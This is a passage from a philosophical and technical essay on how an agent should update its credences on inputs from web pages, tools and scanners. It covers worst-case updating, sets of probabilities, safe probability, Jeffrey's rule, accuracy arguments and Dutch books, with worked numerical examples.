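Van Ommen and colleagues characterise the solution for any finite list of states and reports, provided that the score is proper and continuous. Suppose the agent knew the opponent's mechanism and held the true posteriors. The mechanism is hardest for the agent if, in each state, every report the opponent might give leads to the same score, and no report it avoids would lead to a worse one. If one report did more damage than another, the opponent would use it more often in that state. The agent would then give that state more credence after that report, which would reduce the damage.

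The agent's best reply is to hold the posteriors that the hardest mechanism implies. The worst-case rule is therefore a form of conditioning on receipt that uses the hardest mechanism's probabilities where the agent doesn't know the true ones.

For the logarithmic score, which depends only on the credence in the true state, the condition becomes simpler. Each state must have the same posterior after every report that the opponent uses and that is compatible with it. The authors call this reverse coarsening at random, because ordinary coarsening at random requires a *report* to be equally likely in every *state* compatible with it. In the die example, three has a posterior of 1/6 after either report. They prove that exactly one set of posteriors meets the condition for any prior and any list of reports. (Reports that the opponent never uses must also satisfy an inequality, namely that these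 posteriors add up to no more than 1 over the states the report leaves open.)

Other scores can give different answers. Suppose a parcel is in depot 1 or depot 2 with probability 1/3 each, and in depot 3 or depot 4 with probability 1/6 each. A tracking tool returns either "1 or 2" or "2, 3 or 4". Under the logarithmic score, the worst-case credence in depot 2 is 1/3 after either report. Under the Brier score, it is 0.38 after "1 or 2" and 0.28 after "2, 3 or 4". This is because the Brier score also penalises credence in the wrong depots, and it penalises a credence of 2/3 in one wrong depot more than 1/3 in each of two. The agent therefore needs a higher credence in depot 2 after "1 or 2", which leaves only one alternative, to get the same penalty from either report when the parcel is in depot 2.

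For some lists of reports, the choice of score does not matter as long as the score treats all states alike. This holds when every report leaves exactly two states open, and when every report rules out exactly one state, as in Monty Hall. The second case belongs to a larger class for which it also holds. In this class, given any two reports, we can replace any state found only in the first with some state found only in the second and get another possible report. If a list fits neither the two-state case nor this class, even after we remove reports contained in broader ones and split the list into unconnected parts, then the logarithmic and Brier scores disagree for some prior. The die reports form such a list, so although the two scores agree for a fair die, they disagree for some loaded dice.

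Requiring the score to treat all states alike is a strong condition. In the earlier example of the library with two audits, the agent may not know how the search engine chooses which result to show. Each report leaves open two of the four combinations of audit results. If all four combinations count equally, the worst-case rule is to condition on the report's content, so after seeing a pass the agent's credence that the library passed both audits is 1/2.

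But suppose the agent is scored only on the proposition that the library passed both. The opponent's best choice is now to show a pass whenever there is one. If the agent's credence after a pass is x, its expected Brier score is (1/4)(1 − x)² + (1/2)x², which is lowest at x = 1/3. The right worst-case credence after reading the same page is therefore 1/2 or 1/3, depending on which questions the agent cares about. An ordinary posterior doesn't depend on that. An agent that reads before learning what the user wants to know can't always choose the right worst-case credence.

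One argument for choosing the logarithmic score is that its worst-case rule gives an agent's capital the best guaranteed growth rate, whatever odds it gets, provided the agent bets repeatedly, spreads its money over all the outcomes and reinvests its winnings.

### Keeping a set of source models

An agent could keep every source model it considers possible instead of settling on one set of credences. Its uncertainty is then a set of probability functions, one for each model. Grünwald and Halpern's *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) studies such an agent, which chooses the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The standard way to update the set is to condition each function on the input received.

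Conditioning every probability function in the set can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent has a credence of 2/3 that a library is safe, and a site labels it "safe" or "unsafe". The agent has no idea how the labels relate to the truth. It must guess whether the library is safe, and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before it reads the label, its best plan is to guess "safe" whatever the label, which has an expected loss of 1/3. After it reads the label and conditions every function in the set, its possible credences range from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin now minimises its worst-case expected loss, which is 1/2. This happens whichever label it reads, so the agent can foresee that it will abandon the better plan. Statisticians use the term "dilation" for this widening of the set.

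The agent goes wrong by guarding against a different site after each label. After "safe", it guards against a site that gives that label only to unsafe libraries, and after "unsafe", against a site that gives that label only to unsafe ones. No site in the set does both, because then every library would be unsafe, and under the prior two thirds are safe.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by describing two games against a bookmaker. In the first, the bookmaker picks a probability function from the set before the input arrives, and the agent should stick to its original plan. In the second, the bookmaker picks after seeing the input, and the agent should condition every function in the set on that input. The first game seems to fit most web pages, which are written before the agent reads them. The second would fit an attacker who waits to see which library a search recommends and then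 tampers with it.

They prove when each way of updating is best in the first game. Conditioning the whole set gives a best plan if the set contains every combination of its probabilities for the inputs with its posteriors after each input. The set in the labelling example does not meet this condition, because some combinations would contradict the prior of 2/3.

Ignoring the input gives the lowest worst-case expected loss if the set pairs each of its priors over the hypothesis with at least one source whose outputs are independent of the hypothesis. With a single prior, no plan does better against an independent source than the best fixed choice. That choice has the same expected loss against every source, because its loss depends only on the hypothesis. So no plan can have a lower worst-case expected loss.

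Sometimes neither ignoring the input nor conditioning the whole set of probabilities on it is the best policy. In a version of Monty Hall with a small cost for switching, the best plan is still always to switch. A contestant who ignored the host would keep her door to avoid the cost. If she conditioned her set of probabilities on the host's action, her credence in her own door could be anything from 0 to 1/2, and she would switch slightly less than half the time.

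These results depend on ranking plans by their worst case. The statistician Peter Walley instead counts one plan as at least as good as another only if it does no worse under every function in the set. Grünwald and Halpern (2007) report in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* that conditioning the whole set is the only right way to update by that standard. In the labelling example, though, conditioning would leave the agent with no reason to prefer either guess after reading.

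### Safe probability

Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, asks when an agent can rely on credences that it doesn't believe to be accurate. The agent again starts with a set of probability functions that might be true, but predicts with a single "pragmatic" function. That function is safe for a given kind of prediction if its predictions are, on average, as good as it implies, whichever function in the set is true.

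Suppose an agent knows that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, then reads a page without knowing how the page relates to the truth. The agent can safely ignore the page when predicting whether the hypothesis is true. If it predicts that the hypothesis is true, it will be wrong 10% of the time, as it expects, regardless of how the page relates to the truth.

It is no longer safe for the agent to act on its probability for the hypothesis if the stakes depend on what the page says. Suppose a trader sells a bet for 0.80 that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true, but offers it only when the page says "yes". An agent that then gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.90 expects to gain 0.10 on each bet. If the page says "yes" only when the hypothesis is false, the agent loses 0.80 every time. Agents that act on what they retrieve are often in a similar position, because the text can provide the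 opportunity to act as well as the evidence. For example, an agent may be able to pay money into a fraudster's account only because a file gave it the account number.

Grünwald also restates an earlier result of his and Halpern's to show that conditioning on the content of true reports is in general unsafe. One fairly weak form of safety requires only that the agent's posteriors, averaged over the reports it might get, equal its prior. Conditioning on content meets this requirement if the reports form a partition, because each report then arrives exactly when it is true.

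If two different reports overlap, the content rule can't keep the average posterior equal to the prior for every possible source. Suppose that, in a state where both reports are true, the source gives the second a little more often and the first a little less. The average posterior moves towards the posterior that follows the second report, while the prior stays the same. The average can equal the prior both before and after this change only if the two reports lead to the same posterior, which means that they leave the same states open. So when the source is unknown, the content rule is sure to keep the average equal to the prior only if the possible reports form a partition, with exactly one report true in each state.

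The agent can use this to check a proposed rule quickly. In Monty Hall, the content rule always raises the contestant's credence in her own door from 1/3 to 1/2, so she can tell the rule is wrong without working out the right answer.

The worst-case rule for the die is safe for only some predictions. It assigns "three or four" a credence of 1/3 after either report, which is correct on average whatever the opponent does. It assigns "one" a credence of 1/3 after {1, 2, 3, 4} and 0 after the other report. If the opponent reports {1, 2, 3, 4} after every three and four, that report arrives two thirds of the time, so the average credence in "one" is 2/9 instead of 1/6. An agent using this rule could safely bet on "three or four" at the same odds before or after each roll's report, but could not safely do the same with "one".

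The usual answer to the Monty Hall problem assumes that the host tosses a fair coin when he could open either of two doors. Grünwald shows that, for many ways of scoring her decisions, a contestant who bases them on that assumption does exactly as well on average as she expects, even if the host does something else. He suggests that this may be why people insist on an assumption that nobody has checked.

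### How much caution is reasonable

One objection to worst-case rules is that few sources try to be uninformative. Van Ommen and colleagues accept this, giving the examples of newspapers that want to sell copies and companies that want to look good. They defend the game because it gives the agent a guarantee when it knows nothing about how a source selects its reports. Grünwald and Halpern add that a Bayesian with a natural prior would often reach the same answers as a worst-case rule, as in Monty Hall.

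For true reports, the objection seems weak to me in one respect and stronger in another.

The die agent loses nothing by being cautious, since its rule beats conditioning on the content against every opponent. But the worst-case standard can let an agent waste information. Suppose a page about a bridge might say "1931" or "the 1930s". An opponent never gains by giving the more specific report, so the agent's worst case is reading "the 1930s". If the agent reads "1931", the standard permits any credences that score no worse than the ones it would have had after "the 1930s", even if they give 1931 only a one-in-ten chance. Van Ommen and colleagues leave open how to choose between rules with the same worst-case score.

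The downside of caution is much greater when inputs may be false. The game in *Robust Probability Updating* doesn't cover false inputs, because the opponent isn't allowed to lie, though the paper suggests relaxing that rule in future work. Grünwald and Halpern don't discuss false inputs, but the results on sets of probabilities seem to cover them, because the input is a variable that can have any relation to the hypothesis. The same is true of Grünwald's example of safely ignoring a page, but his result about partitions concerns only true reports.

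A true report rules out any state in which it would be false, so if the agent considers such a state possible, the report's source can't be independent of the state. But the labels on a site that may lie could be unrelated to the truth. If the agent can't exclude this possibility, the theorem about ignoring inputs implies that it should disregard the site. An agent that always did this would learn nothing from unfamiliar pages.

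To avoid this, the agent needs some limits on how bad the source can be. Suppose it knows only that the labelling site calls at least 60% of safe libraries "safe" and at most 50% of unsafe libraries "safe". The opponent does the most damage by setting the rates at exactly 60% and 50%, so the worst-case credences are the posteriors for that source, 0.545 after "safe" and 0.444 after "unsafe". These credences guarantee an expected Brier score no worse than 0.247, slightly better than the agent would get without reading the label. But if the site is in fact right 90% of the time, the agent scores 0.212, when it could have scored 0.090 had it known the site's accuracy.

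The case for caution is stronger when someone plants the inputs, because the agent then faces a real opponent. A fraudster may be able to test pages on a copy of the agent before publishing one. A source model based on past pages can fail once the people writing pages adapt to the agent, but a worst-case guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the agent's update rule.

A fraudster is still not the opponent in the game, who wants the agent to be inaccurate in any direction. Someone distributing unsafe libraries wants "safe" labels on them, and has little reason to attack the labels on safe ones. The agent could therefore assume that the site labels 90% of safe libraries correctly, and guard only against "safe" labels on up to half of the unsafe ones. Its worst-case credences become 0.643 after "safe" and 0.167 after "unsafe". The table gives the expected Brier scores, which compare with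 0.250 for not reading:

| How the site behaves | Agent assumes 90% accuracy | Agent guards against both kinds of error | Agent guards against planted praise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| Calls 90% of safe and 50% of unsafe libraries "safe" | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.202 |
| Calls 60% of safe and 50% of unsafe libraries "safe" | 0.370 | 0.247 | 0.287 |

An agent that guards only against planted praise avoids most of the loss that broader caution causes on an honest site, and is still protected from the attack it expects. But if a competitor also pays for "unsafe" labels on safe libraries, the agent does worse than if it had not read the site.

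## Inputs that change confidence without making anything certain

Most of the rules so far make an agent certain either that an input is true or that it arrived. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that people often learn without becoming certain of anything relevant. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) discusses Jeffrey's best-known example, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, her credences are 0.30 that it is green, 0.30 that it is blue and 0.40 that it is violet. Afterwards they are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Jeffrey doubted that any proposition available to her captured exactly what she saw. Without one, she has nothing to conditionalise on, and the most anyone can do is describe the effect on her credences.

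### Two readings of "80% confident"

Jeffrey's rule takes those effects as its input. If an experience moves the agent's credence in E to q, then

new credence in H = q × p(H | E) + (1 − q) × p(H | not E)

The agent's credences conditional on E, and conditional on not-E, stay as they were. Philosophers call this rigidity. When q is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation.

Jeffrey's rule takes the agent's new credence in E as its input. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence instead takes a likelihood ratio for E, which determines how far the credence moves from its earlier value. The agent multiplies its odds on E by this ratio and then adjusts its other credences as it would under Jeffrey's rule.

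Suppose a scanner reports that it is "80% confident" a software library is malicious, and the agent's prior for this is 0.1. On Jeffrey's reading, the agent's credence that the library is malicious becomes 0.8. On Pearl's reading, the score can be treated as a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. This raises the agent's odds from 1/9 to 4/9, a credence of 0.31.

| Proposition | Before the scan | Score sets the credence | Score supplies a ratio of 4 |
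|---|---|---|---|
| The library is malicious | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Hackers control the account | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The right reading depends on how the developers calibrated the scanner. Suppose half of the libraries in their test set were malicious, and 80% of those that scored "80%" were malicious. Malicious libraries then got this score four times as often as safe ones, so the agent should use the ratio of 4. If only 10% of the test libraries were malicious, but still 80% of those that scored "80%", the ratio is 36, and the agent should indeed end up at 0.8.

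Even then, Jeffrey's reading fails if the agent has relevant information that the scanner didn't use. Suppose the agent already distrusts the publisher, so its prior that the library is malicious is 0.3, and its reasons for distrust don't affect how the scanner scores a malicious library or a safe one. With a likelihood ratio of 36, its credence should rise to 0.94. Copying the scanner's score would ignore what the agent knew about the publisher.

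It therefore seems better to represent a tool's confidence score as a likelihood ratio, as long as the agent estimates that ratio from the tool's track record and doesn't take the score at face value. Updating by that ratio is just conditioning on having received the score.

The two readings also give different results when the agent receives more than one score. Suppose a second scanner, with independent errors, reports 60%, and half of its test set was also malicious. If the agent adopts each score as its credence, it ends at 0.6 or 0.8, depending on which score it receives last. If it converts each score to a likelihood ratio, it multiplies its odds by 4 and by 1.5 and ends at 0.4 in either order.

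Both methods assume rigidity, which may not hold. Grünwald and Halpern show that Jeffrey's rule gives the right credences about the world exactly when a generalised form of coarsening at random holds. In the scanner case, the score must be equally likely for every kind of malicious library, and equally likely for every kind of safe one. If the scanner detects malicious code more reliably when it arrives through a hacked account, a high score is extra evidence of hacking, and the table's last row is too low.

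### The rule that minimises expected Brier inaccuracy

Strict propriety was enough to single out conditionalisation when the possible inputs formed a partition, but Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, found that it does not single out Jeffrey's rule here. They suppose that experience fixes the agent's new credence in E and places no other constraint on its credences. Among the credences that meet this constraint, the agent should choose those with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from its old credences.

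Suppose there are four worlds, E is true in the first two, and the agent's credence in E moves from 0.6 to 0.8.

| World | Old credence | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (E true) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| 2 (E true) | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| 3 (E false) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 4 (E false) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.640 | 0.694 | 0.680 |

Jeffrey's rule multiplies the credence in each world in E by 0.8/0.6 and the credence in each world outside E by 0.2/0.4, which preserves the ratios within each group. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule adds 0.1 to the credence in each world in E and subtracts 0.1 from the credence in each world outside it. If the subtraction would make a credence negative, the rule sets that credence to 0 and subtracts more from the other worlds outside E.

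To see why adding wins, write b for the old credences and x for the new ones. The expected Brier score of x is

Σ (x(w) − b(w))² + 1 − Σ b(w)², summed over all worlds w

Only the first sum depends on x. So the agent should move to the credences that satisfy the constraint and are nearest in straight-line distance. This spreads the change evenly.

This rule has some odd consequences. World 4 drops to 0, although nothing has ruled it out. If the credence in E rises to 1, the first two worlds get 0.7 and 0.3, whereas conditionalising on E would give them 0.833 and 0.167. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept the mismatch. In their view, conditionalisation applies when evidence removes worlds from consideration, and a world with a credence of 0 need not have been removed. They count it as an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a credence from 0.

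Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, thinks the rule is irrational. In his example, someone is nearly sure that the car behind a door is blue and has a credence of about 0.0005 in ghosts, treating the two questions as independent. The door opens, and in fairly good light she becomes 99% confident that the car is red. The rule adds about 0.94 of credence to the two worlds with a red car, split equally between the one with ghosts and the one without. Her credence in ghosts jumps to 0.47. If she had become certain that the car was red and conditionalised, it would have stayed at 0.0005.

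Levinstein points out that the logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey's rule instead. The expected logarithmic score of x is −Σ b(w) ln x(w). Moving a little credence from one world in E to another changes this sum in proportion to the difference between their values of b(w)/x(w). At the minimum, no such move can lower the sum, so b(w)/x(w) must be the same throughout E, and likewise outside it. The new credences are therefore proportional to the old ones within each group. In the example, Jeffrey's credences have an expected logarithmic score of 1.27. The alternative's score is infinite because it gives zero credence to a world whose old credence was 0.1.

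Someone who favors the Brier score could add rigidity as a constraint, which leaves Jeffrey's answer as the only one available. Leitgeb and Pettigrew allow this, but they think accuracy doesn't settle which constraints to choose, and they agree with Richard Bradley that rigidity is sometimes the wrong one. Levinstein replies that requiring structure for its own sake looks ad hoc when the agent expects to be less accurate as a result. He concludes that the Brier score should be rejected, even as a measure of credences at a single time.

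That conclusion seems too strong. It comes from scoring the new credences with old ones that the agent already has reason to abandon. An agent that knows how probable the input was in each world can instead condition on having received it. Suppose the input was equally probable in worlds 1 and 2, equally probable in worlds 3 and 4, and 2.67 times as probable in the first pair as in the second. Conditioning then gives exactly Jeffrey's numbers. Under those credences, Jeffrey's expected Brier score is 0.014 better than the alternative's, the same margin by which it was worse before. So the Brier score and Jeffrey's rule conflict only when the agent accepts a new credence in E without an account of what produced it.

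In *Learning & Value Change*, Gallow argues that existing accuracy arguments rely on assumptions about evidence that the pursuit of accuracy can't justify. On his account, a learning experience changes how the agent values accuracy, and that change makes the new credences rational.

### Free information under Jeffrey's rule

Good's theorem, that free information never has negative expected value, assumed that the agent would learn which cell of a partition was true. Paul Graves proved in 1989 that the result also holds if the agent will instead make a Jeffrey shift. Skyrms sketches the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*.

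Before the experience, the agent may be unable to describe what it will see. But it can list the credences it might end up with and assign each set a probability. These possible outcomes form a partition, since it will end up with exactly one set. Graves assumes that

p(H | my later credences are r) = r(H)

for every hypothesis H about the world. This is Reflection again, with the agent's later self as the expert. It expresses the agent's view that the coming change is a legitimate way of learning. Given Reflection, an agent that ends up with credences r has the credences it would have had by conditionalising on "my later credences are r". Good's proof then applies with these propositions in place of experimental results.

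Suppose installing the library is worth 1 if it is safe and −4 if it is malicious, and not installing it is worth 0. With a credence of 0.1 that the library is malicious, the agent would install it, for an expected value of 0.5. Now suppose the agent expects the scan to raise that credence to 0.8 with probability 0.1 and lower it to 0.022 with probability 0.9. It would refuse to install in the first case and install in the second, for an expected value of 0.89. The scan therefore raises the expected value of the decision from 0.5 to 0.8.

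Graves also assumes rigidity and, for simplicity, a finite number of possible posteriors. Skyrms shows that neither assumption is essential. If there are finitely many worlds, each with positive probability, any change of credence counts as a Jeffrey shift on the individual worlds, so assuming rigidity adds no restriction. The theorem needs only a suitably general form of Reflection, under which the average of the agent's possible later credences equals its prior, and the fact that the value of the agent's best option is a convex function of its credences. Convexity means that the average of the function's values is never below its value at the average credences.

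The result still requires that the information be free, as in Good's theorem, and that the agent be sure it will choose the best option by its later credences. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had performed the act. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Skyrms supposes that she offers the agent a look inside before it chooses, and that her predictions are just as accurate for those who get this offer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would refuse to look, because after looking it would take both the box and the thousand whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the million isn't there.

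For an agent that uses tools, Reflection is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the agent always adopts the scanner's score as its credence, but only 15% of the libraries that score 80% are malicious. Installing a library with that score is worth 0.25 on average, yet the agent rejects them all. *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin 2019) shows that, even when rigidity holds, some sequences of uncertain but non-misleading observations will foreseeably leave an agent using Jeffrey's rule nearly certain of a falsehood. An agent that foresaw this about itself would violate Reflection, so Graves's theorem would not imply that it should keep observing.

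### Evidence that later discredits the source

Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that rigidity prevents an agent from changing its mind about an input. Suppose an image-recognition tool reports that a car in a photograph is red, and the agent raises its credence in that claim from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent then learns that someone took the photograph under red light. The report is no longer evidence of the car's color, so the agent's credence should fall back to 0.5.

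Under Jeffrey's rule, learning about the light can't change the agent's 0.8 credence that the car is red. Before the report, the agent's credence that the light was red was the same whether or not it supposed the car was red. Rigidity keeps both of these conditional credences fixed, so they are still equal after the report, and the colour of the light is still no evidence about the colour of the car. Pearl's method gives the same result if the agent applies the likelihood ratio only to "the car is red".

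Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. Rigidity fails for "red" and "not red", because the report ought to change how the agent connects the car's colour with the light. On an appropriate partition, the rule does let later evidence discredit the source. For example, suppose the light is red with probability 0.2. In ordinary light, the tool reports "red" for 90% of red cars and 10% of others. In red light, it reports "red" for two thirds of cars of any colour.

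| Combination | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, ordinary light | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| Red car, red light | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Other car, ordinary light | 0.40 | 0.075 |
| Other car, red light | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The agent's credence that the car is red is again 0.8. It drops to 0.5 if the agent learns that the light was red, because the two remaining rows are equally probable, and rises to 0.9 if the agent learns that the light was ordinary. This is the same joint update on claim and source used earlier for planted pages.

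Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem, either for Jeffrey's rule or for the two rival theories of uncertainty to which Weisberg later extended his objection. The replies do seem to rescue the rule, but something other than the rule must then determine the four new credences, because Jeffrey's rule takes them as given.

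Weisberg argues that neither conditionalisation nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both holism and commutativity, two things people want from a rule for learning. Holism means that the import of an experience always depends on background assumptions, and commutativity means that the order in which evidence arrives should not matter. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed treating each experience as a fixed set of likelihood ratios, which makes the order irrelevant. But if the ratios are fixed, it is hard to see how the same experience could mean different things to agents with different background beliefs.

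*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* examines the argument from commutativity to Field's proposal. A theorem of Wagner's implies that, under weak assumptions, fixed ratios can describe the effects of two experiences if their order makes no difference and each always affects the same partition. The essay notes that this is not yet an objection, since someone would still have to show that fixed ratios have unacceptable consequences. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, following Marc Lange, give up commutativity instead. An experience that moves one agent to 0.8 might move another to 0.5, so reversing the order of the new credences isn't the same as reversing the order of the experiences.

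In the photograph case, an agent can have both things Weisberg wants. The likelihoods of the report in the four rows are 0.9, 0.67, 0.1 and 0.67. They don't depend on the agent's credences, so updating on the report commutes with updating on other independent evidence, and an agent that suspects red light will still learn less about the car from the report. Sources of error that the agent never thought of are harder to handle. If its partition doesn't include the light, no choice of ratios will determine how it should respond on learning that the light was red. An agent that keeps its transcript can add the new possibility and recalculate from the original report, but one that has stored only the number 0.8 can't.

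In 2014 Gallow accepted Weisberg's argument and traced the failure to theory-dependent evidence, where what the agent has learned depends on which background theory is true. In our example, the agent might learn from the photograph that the car is red if the light is ordinary, but it learns nothing about the colour if the light is red. Gallow proposes a rule that combines the responses appropriate to each theory, which reduces to conditionalisation when the evidence is the same under every theory. If the agent's credence in red light stayed at 0.2, its credence in a red car would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and would return to 0.5 if it later learned that the light was red. The result is still a Jeffrey shift on the four combinations of car colour and lighting, so the proposal is perhaps best seen as a theory of where Jeffrey's inputs come from.

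Yablo also rejects rigidity, but his reason has nothing to do with discredited sources. He thinks that in learning *that* a claim is true, an agent usually gets some idea of *how* it is true. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and an observer learns that at least one landed heads. Conditionalising on that proposition gives a credence of 1/3 that both did. Yablo varies how she learns it:

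- A sign tells her that it is not the case that neither coin landed heads. The answer is 1/3.
- She sees one coin land heads, but can't tell whose it is. The other coin still has an even chance, so the answer is 1/2.
- She sees a coin lying heads up on two occasions, and can't tell whether it was the same coin. If she thinks it equally likely that she saw the same coin twice or both coins, the answer is 3/4.

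Under a rule called active conditioning, an agent lists the facts that the learning event might have presented to her, such as "Al's coin landed heads". For each fact, she takes her old credence in a hypothesis H, conditional on that fact being the whole of what the event presented. Her new credence in H is the average of these, weighted by her new credences about which fact it was. Under this rule, logically equivalent sentences can support different conclusions. For example, "your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken" is true in exactly the same cases as "your ankle is sprained", but a patient who hears the longer sentence from a doctor should become more worried about a break.

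A defender of conditionalisation would answer that the patient learned not only the sentence's content but also that the doctor chose those words. Yablo anticipates this reply and calls it a just-so story, because a full description of how someone learned something would be bafflingly complex, and nobody has prior credences about what each such description would imply. This complaint is fair for people watching coins but has less force for an agent that receives text, because the exact words are on record. The agent would still need to estimate how much more often doctors say such a thing when the ankle is broken than when it is not, and Yablo's rule also requires a roughly similar judgement.

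### What remains of coherence

Jeffrey called his general position radical probabilism. On this view, a rational agent need never become certain of anything it observes, and no fixed formula need govern how its credences change. According to *Radical Probabilism*, a 2020 forum essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, coherence still requires the agent's credences to obey the probability axioms at each moment. The agent must also be unable to predict which way they will move, since a bookmaker who could predict this could profit from it. Demski adds that the credences should eventually settle down and be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims the agent believes to degree 0.8 turn out true. Conditionalising doesn't guarantee calibration if the truth is not among the hypotheses the agent started with.

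Decision theory also supports the ban on predictable movement. Skyrms's version of Graves's theorem shows that an agent satisfying Reflection can expect learning to do no harm. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) reasons in the other direction. It treats learning as a black box that turns present credences into future ones, and assumes only that this process does not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. If there are finitely many possibilities, the agent's present credences must then equal the average of its possible future ones.

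Some natural-looking rules fail because they let an agent predict how its confidence will change before it receives the input. Under one extension of Jeffrey's rule, minimum relative entropy, the agent makes the smallest change to its credences that fits the new information, using a logarithmic measure of distance. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the case of a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Headquarters tells her by radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular half of it. Minimum relative entropy raises her credence that she is in Blue territory from 0.5 to 0.53. Any odds other than even would also have raised it, so she could have predicted the increase before hearing the message.

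Radical probabilism may be closer to conditionalisation than it looks. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalisation in a larger model if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. So an agent that meets this requirement behaves as though it had conditionalised on something, even if it can't say what. The observer with the cloth may have no words for it, but an agent with a scanner can conditionalise on the printed score.

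## What follows if an agent becomes certain of a falsehood

An agent that treats what it reads as settled can become certain of something false. For example, it might copy an outdated departure time from a web page into its notes and never question it again. Several philosophers have argued that such an agent should conditionalise on the falsehood, just as it would on a truth. Their view answers a different question from Schoenfield's theorem that conditioning on having received an input has the highest expected accuracy, although the two seem to conflict.

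### Factive and non-factive conditionalisation

Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls a version of conditionalisation factive if it covers only cases where the agent conditionalises on something true, and non-factive if it also covers falsehoods. Frank Ramsey's early version was factive, because it was about how people should respond to a fact they had observed. Bas van Fraassen's version is non-factive, because it counts as evidence any proposition to which the agent now gives probability 1.

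Rescorla prefers non-factive versions because people who use Bayesian methods often have misplaced certainty, which is a credence of 1 in a falsehood. For example, a statistician may date a fossil from a faulty carbon measurement, or a player in a game may be wrong about another player's move. Rescorla points out that researchers in many fields find it useful to model agents as certain of their data, and need a rule for such agents, though he has some sympathy with the objection that people in these situations shouldn't be certain and should use Jeffrey's rule instead. In *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022), he considers a scientist who only takes her data to be true for some purposes. She still needs a rule, because there are better and worse ways to fit her other credences to that assumption.

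His version of the rule applies only if the new certainty produces all the other changes in the agent's credences. Suppose someone sees a vase in dim light and becomes certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. If she had thought the two colours equally likely, conditionalising on "blue or green" would leave her only 50% confident that it is green. The glimpse raised her confidence in green by more than that certainty can explain, so she shouldn't conditionalise on "blue or green".

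### A Dutch book against an agent that may be misinformed

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis proved that a bookmaker can make one against any agent that is about to learn which cell of a partition is true and plans not to conditionalise. In *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, Staffel and De Bona (2023) use an example to show why Lewis's proof must assume that the agent learns only truths. The example below uses their numbers.

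Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that a flight left on time, and 0.4 that it left on time and will land before noon. The agent is about to read a status page that shows either "on time" or "late", and will become certain of whichever it reads. Conditionalising on "on time" would give the agent a credence of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 that the flight will land before noon, but it plans to adopt 0.4 instead.

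A bookmaker who knows this offers three bets, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time:

- Before reading, the agent pays 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if the flight left on time and lands before noon.
- Before reading, the agent also pays 0.08 for a bet that returns 0.40 if the flight left late.
- If the agent becomes certain that the flight left on time, it sells for 0.40 a bet that returns 1 if the flight lands before noon.

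If the page is right, the agent always loses 0.08. But if the page says "on time" when the flight left late, and the flight lands after noon, the agent gains 0.32.

Rescorla repairs the proof by changing the third bet. The bookmaker now offers it whatever the page shows, but cancels it and refunds the price if the flight in fact left late. An agent certain that the flight left late has no objection, because it expects the bookmaker to cancel the bet.

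| Page | Flight | Lewis's bets | Rescorla's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On time" | Left on time | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| "On time" | Left late, lands before noon | −0.68 | −0.08 |
| "On time" | Left late, lands after noon | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| "Late" | Left on time, lands before noon | +0.52 | −0.08 |
| "Late" | Left on time, lands after noon | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| "Late" | Left late | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The first two bets together are equivalent to one bet, which the agent buys for 0.08. If the flight left on time, this bet wins 0.60 for a landing before noon and loses 0.40 for a later one. If the flight left late, the bet pays nothing. The agent values the bet at 0 after reading "late", and also after reading "on time", since 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0. So the agent gives away a bet it bought for 0.08, whether or not the page is right. If the agent had planned to conditionalise, it would value the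 bet at 0.10 after reading "on time", and the bookmaker could not be sure of getting the bet back for nothing.

### Accuracy dominance

Pettigrew and Briggs give a similar argument about accuracy. They score a prior and an updating plan as a pair by adding the inaccuracy of the prior to the inaccuracy of the posterior. They prove that if the plan does not conditionalise on the prior, some other pair that does conditionalise has a lower total inaccuracy in every state. This holds for any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the scores of individual credences.

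The theorem shows that the prior and the plan fit together badly, but not which of them the agent should change. Pettigrew and Briggs compare this with someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes her mind and sells them for slightly less in the afternoon. She would have had more money if she had neither bought nor sold them, but selling them wasn't irrational.

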